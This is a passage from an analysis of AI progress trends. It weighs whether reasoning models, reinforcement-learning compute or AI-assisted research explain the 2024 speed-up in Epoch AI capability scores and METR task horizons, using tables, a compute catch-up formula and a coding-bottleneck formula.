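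Reasoning models could still have caused the break despite this mismatch, because Epoch AI fitted joined lines, which can't show a jump. If scores jumped in September, the fitted line would have to start rising faster before then to reach the higher scores. When two separate lines are fitted with a split at September 2024, extending the later one backwards shows that it meets the earlier one in about October 2023. A joined fit would therefore tend to put the break between October 2023 and September 2024, and April is in the middle of that range.

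The improvement already under way in non-reasoning models in spring 2024 is harder to attribute to reasoning models. In the Epoch AI data, the top score among non-reasoning models rose at about 11 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Gemini 1.5 Pro on 24 September, not far below the reasoning models' later pace.

Some of the progress in later non-reasoning models may have come from reasoning models. Epoch AI suspects that xAI trained the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 on reasoning models' outputs, because that version did so well on a mathematics contest. But Gemini 1.5 Pro came out only 12 days after o1-preview, too soon to have been trained on o1-preview's outputs, so something else must have ended the flat year that followed GPT-4.

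Task horizons can support either side of the argument over whether reasoning models caused a break, depending on the starting point. On METR's original suite, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes. Six weeks later, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet without reasoning training reached about 30 minutes. The table shows the average pace of horizon growth up to that Claude model and after it, calculated from METR's figures in the Epoch AI dataset and the GPT-4o release date.

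| From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 196 days |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 96 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 121 days |

Measured from GPT-4, non-reasoning models improved at exactly the old long-run pace, and growth sped up only once reasoning models took over. Measured from GPT-4o, non-reasoning models were already improving faster than reasoning models did later. The first comparison is somewhat better because it covers more than twice as much time, but both conclusions are weak because each relies on only two endpoints.

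### How much reasoning training adds

DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the company built its reasoning model R1 from its ordinary model V3. R1 came out 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher on the ECI, 139.7 against 133.1. That is almost six months of progress at the recent pace, and enough to explain a jump of about five points at the frontier. Google's reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 1.0 point above the ordinary version released the month before.

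The effect on task horizons was smaller. R1's horizon was 27 minutes and V3's was 18, a difference of just over half a doubling, and the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily. Reasoning training could have raised horizons more at other companies. Still, one improvement of this size can't explain a pace that stayed fast for two years, so reasoning models can explain it only if they kept improving quickly after the first ones appeared.

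It is also unclear which part of the change mattered most. Epoch AI warns that, within a few months, developers began using much more reinforcement learning, and models began writing out their reasoning and using more compute to answer each question. On benchmarks, the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet did only slightly better than its likely base model for a given length of answer, and most of its advantage came from writing much longer answers. If that is typical, further progress could make each answer more expensive, whereas an improvement from training alone need not.

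### Coding, mathematics and tasks without written reasoning

If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, the effect should be clearest on tasks where a computer can check the answers. That fits the three measures on which progress sped up, which mostly test programming and mathematics. Epoch AI says developers have explicitly targeted both.

This test lacks a good comparison group because researchers have no measure of hard-to-check work that goes back well before 2024. WeirdML, the measure that showed no speed-up, is an imperfect substitute because it also consists of automatically scored programming tasks.

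Testing models without written reasoning gives a better comparison. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how long people take to answer questions that a model gets right half the time without first writing out any steps. This horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019, and for GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes. Such slow growth over the whole period makes a large speed-up in 2024 unlikely on this measure, as one would expect if the speed-up claimed for agents required written reasoning.

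But the study can't isolate the effect of reasoning models. METR's horizons were already doubling faster than once a year before o1, and its tasks often require a model to use software over many steps, so some of the difference between the two trends must have another cause.

### The case for a temporary speed-up

The reasoning explanation's most specific prediction is that the fast growth should end. In 2025, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as it had for o1's four months earlier. Developers could increase this compute so quickly because they started with so little. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 used only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $1 million. Total training compute was growing only about 4x a year, and reasoning compute can't outgrow the total for long.

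The time until reasoning compute catches up with the largest total is roughly:

years = log₁₀(F / R) / (r − g)

Here F is the compute of the largest training run, R is the current reasoning compute, and r and g are their yearly growth rates in powers of ten, with r for reasoning compute and g for the largest run. If F is 10^26 FLOP and R is DeepSeek's figure, F/R is about 170. If reasoning compute grows tenfold every four months, r is 3, and if the largest run grows 4x a year, g is 0.6. Reasoning compute would then catch up with the largest run in about 11 months, or in 8 to 15 months if each tenfold increase takes three to five months. Counting from R1's release in January 2025, this suggests a slowdown in compute growth between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

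In one forecast made after METR's January 2026 update, progress slows during 2026 and horizons return to doubling every seven months in 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven. The series would then continue at the old slope from a higher level, and the apparent trend break would turn out to be a level jump spread over two years.

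The argument depends on compute having driven the gains. Microsoft's small model Phi-4-reasoning got impressive benchmark scores with less than 0.01% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Its developers had first trained it on examples of reasoning written by another model, which probably explains much of its success. Epoch AI acknowledged that better data or algorithms might have caused most of the gains, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slowed. It also noted that developers might run out of suitable problems to train on, which could slow progress.

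The predicted slowdown hasn't clearly arrived so far. Reinforcement learning may already have made up a third of Grok 4's training compute in July 2025, so the catch-up seems to have happened roughly on schedule at one developer. Yet the ECI record stayed close to its straight line through June 2026, and METR reported a 3.6-month doubling time that November. By mid-August, after two months without a new record, the ECI record was 2.0 points below the line in Epoch AI's data, still within the 90% prediction interval.

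The horizon record is also compatible with some slowing. From Claude Opus 4.5 to METR's 27-hour model, horizons doubled every 120 to 154 days, depending on when that model came out. A doubling time of 120 days is close to the pace since 2024, while 154 days is between that pace and the earlier seven months. The forecast for 2027 has not yet been tested.

### AI-assisted research as a rival cause

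AI systems that help build their successors could also speed up progress, but they are unlikely to have caused the 2024 ECI break. Coding tools probably gave researchers little help until systems such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex appeared in autumn 2025, about 18 months after the break.

METR's study of Anthropic doesn't contradict this, because METR looked for a later speed-up and treated the fast growth after the 2024 break as the normal pace. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace has doubled, other causes would account for an increase of about 1.2x. METR thinks those causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, so AI assistance may not have started this later speed-up either.

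Whether AI assistance could have such a large effect depends on how much research work it speeds up. Kwa considers the case where work other than writing code is a strict bottleneck, so that faster coding helps only up to a limit. The standard formula for such a limit is:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − c) + c / k)

Here c is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI helped, and k is how much faster they now code. If coding took half their time, making it four times faster would speed up research by 1.6x, and even instant coding would only double the speed of research. To reach a 1.8x speedup, coding would have to become nine times faster, or AI would have to help with other work as well. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the assumptions behind this analysis.

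AI assistance should also speed up other companies that use similar tools. The evidence for that is weaker, since METR's estimate is lower when it includes all developers, and Google found no significant overall acceleration of its own research. Anthropic may use AI more heavily or more effectively, but showing that would require comparable figures from other companies.

The two explanations lead to opposite forecasts. Reinforcement learning should add less as its compute growth slows, while Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration from AI assistance over the next year. If AI assistance grew just as the gains from reinforcement learning faded, the combined trend could stay almost straight in 2026, and neither change would be visible. Telling them apart would require dated records of reinforcement learning compute and staff productivity. METR saw such internal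 data at Anthropic, but outsiders have only a redacted report. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers.
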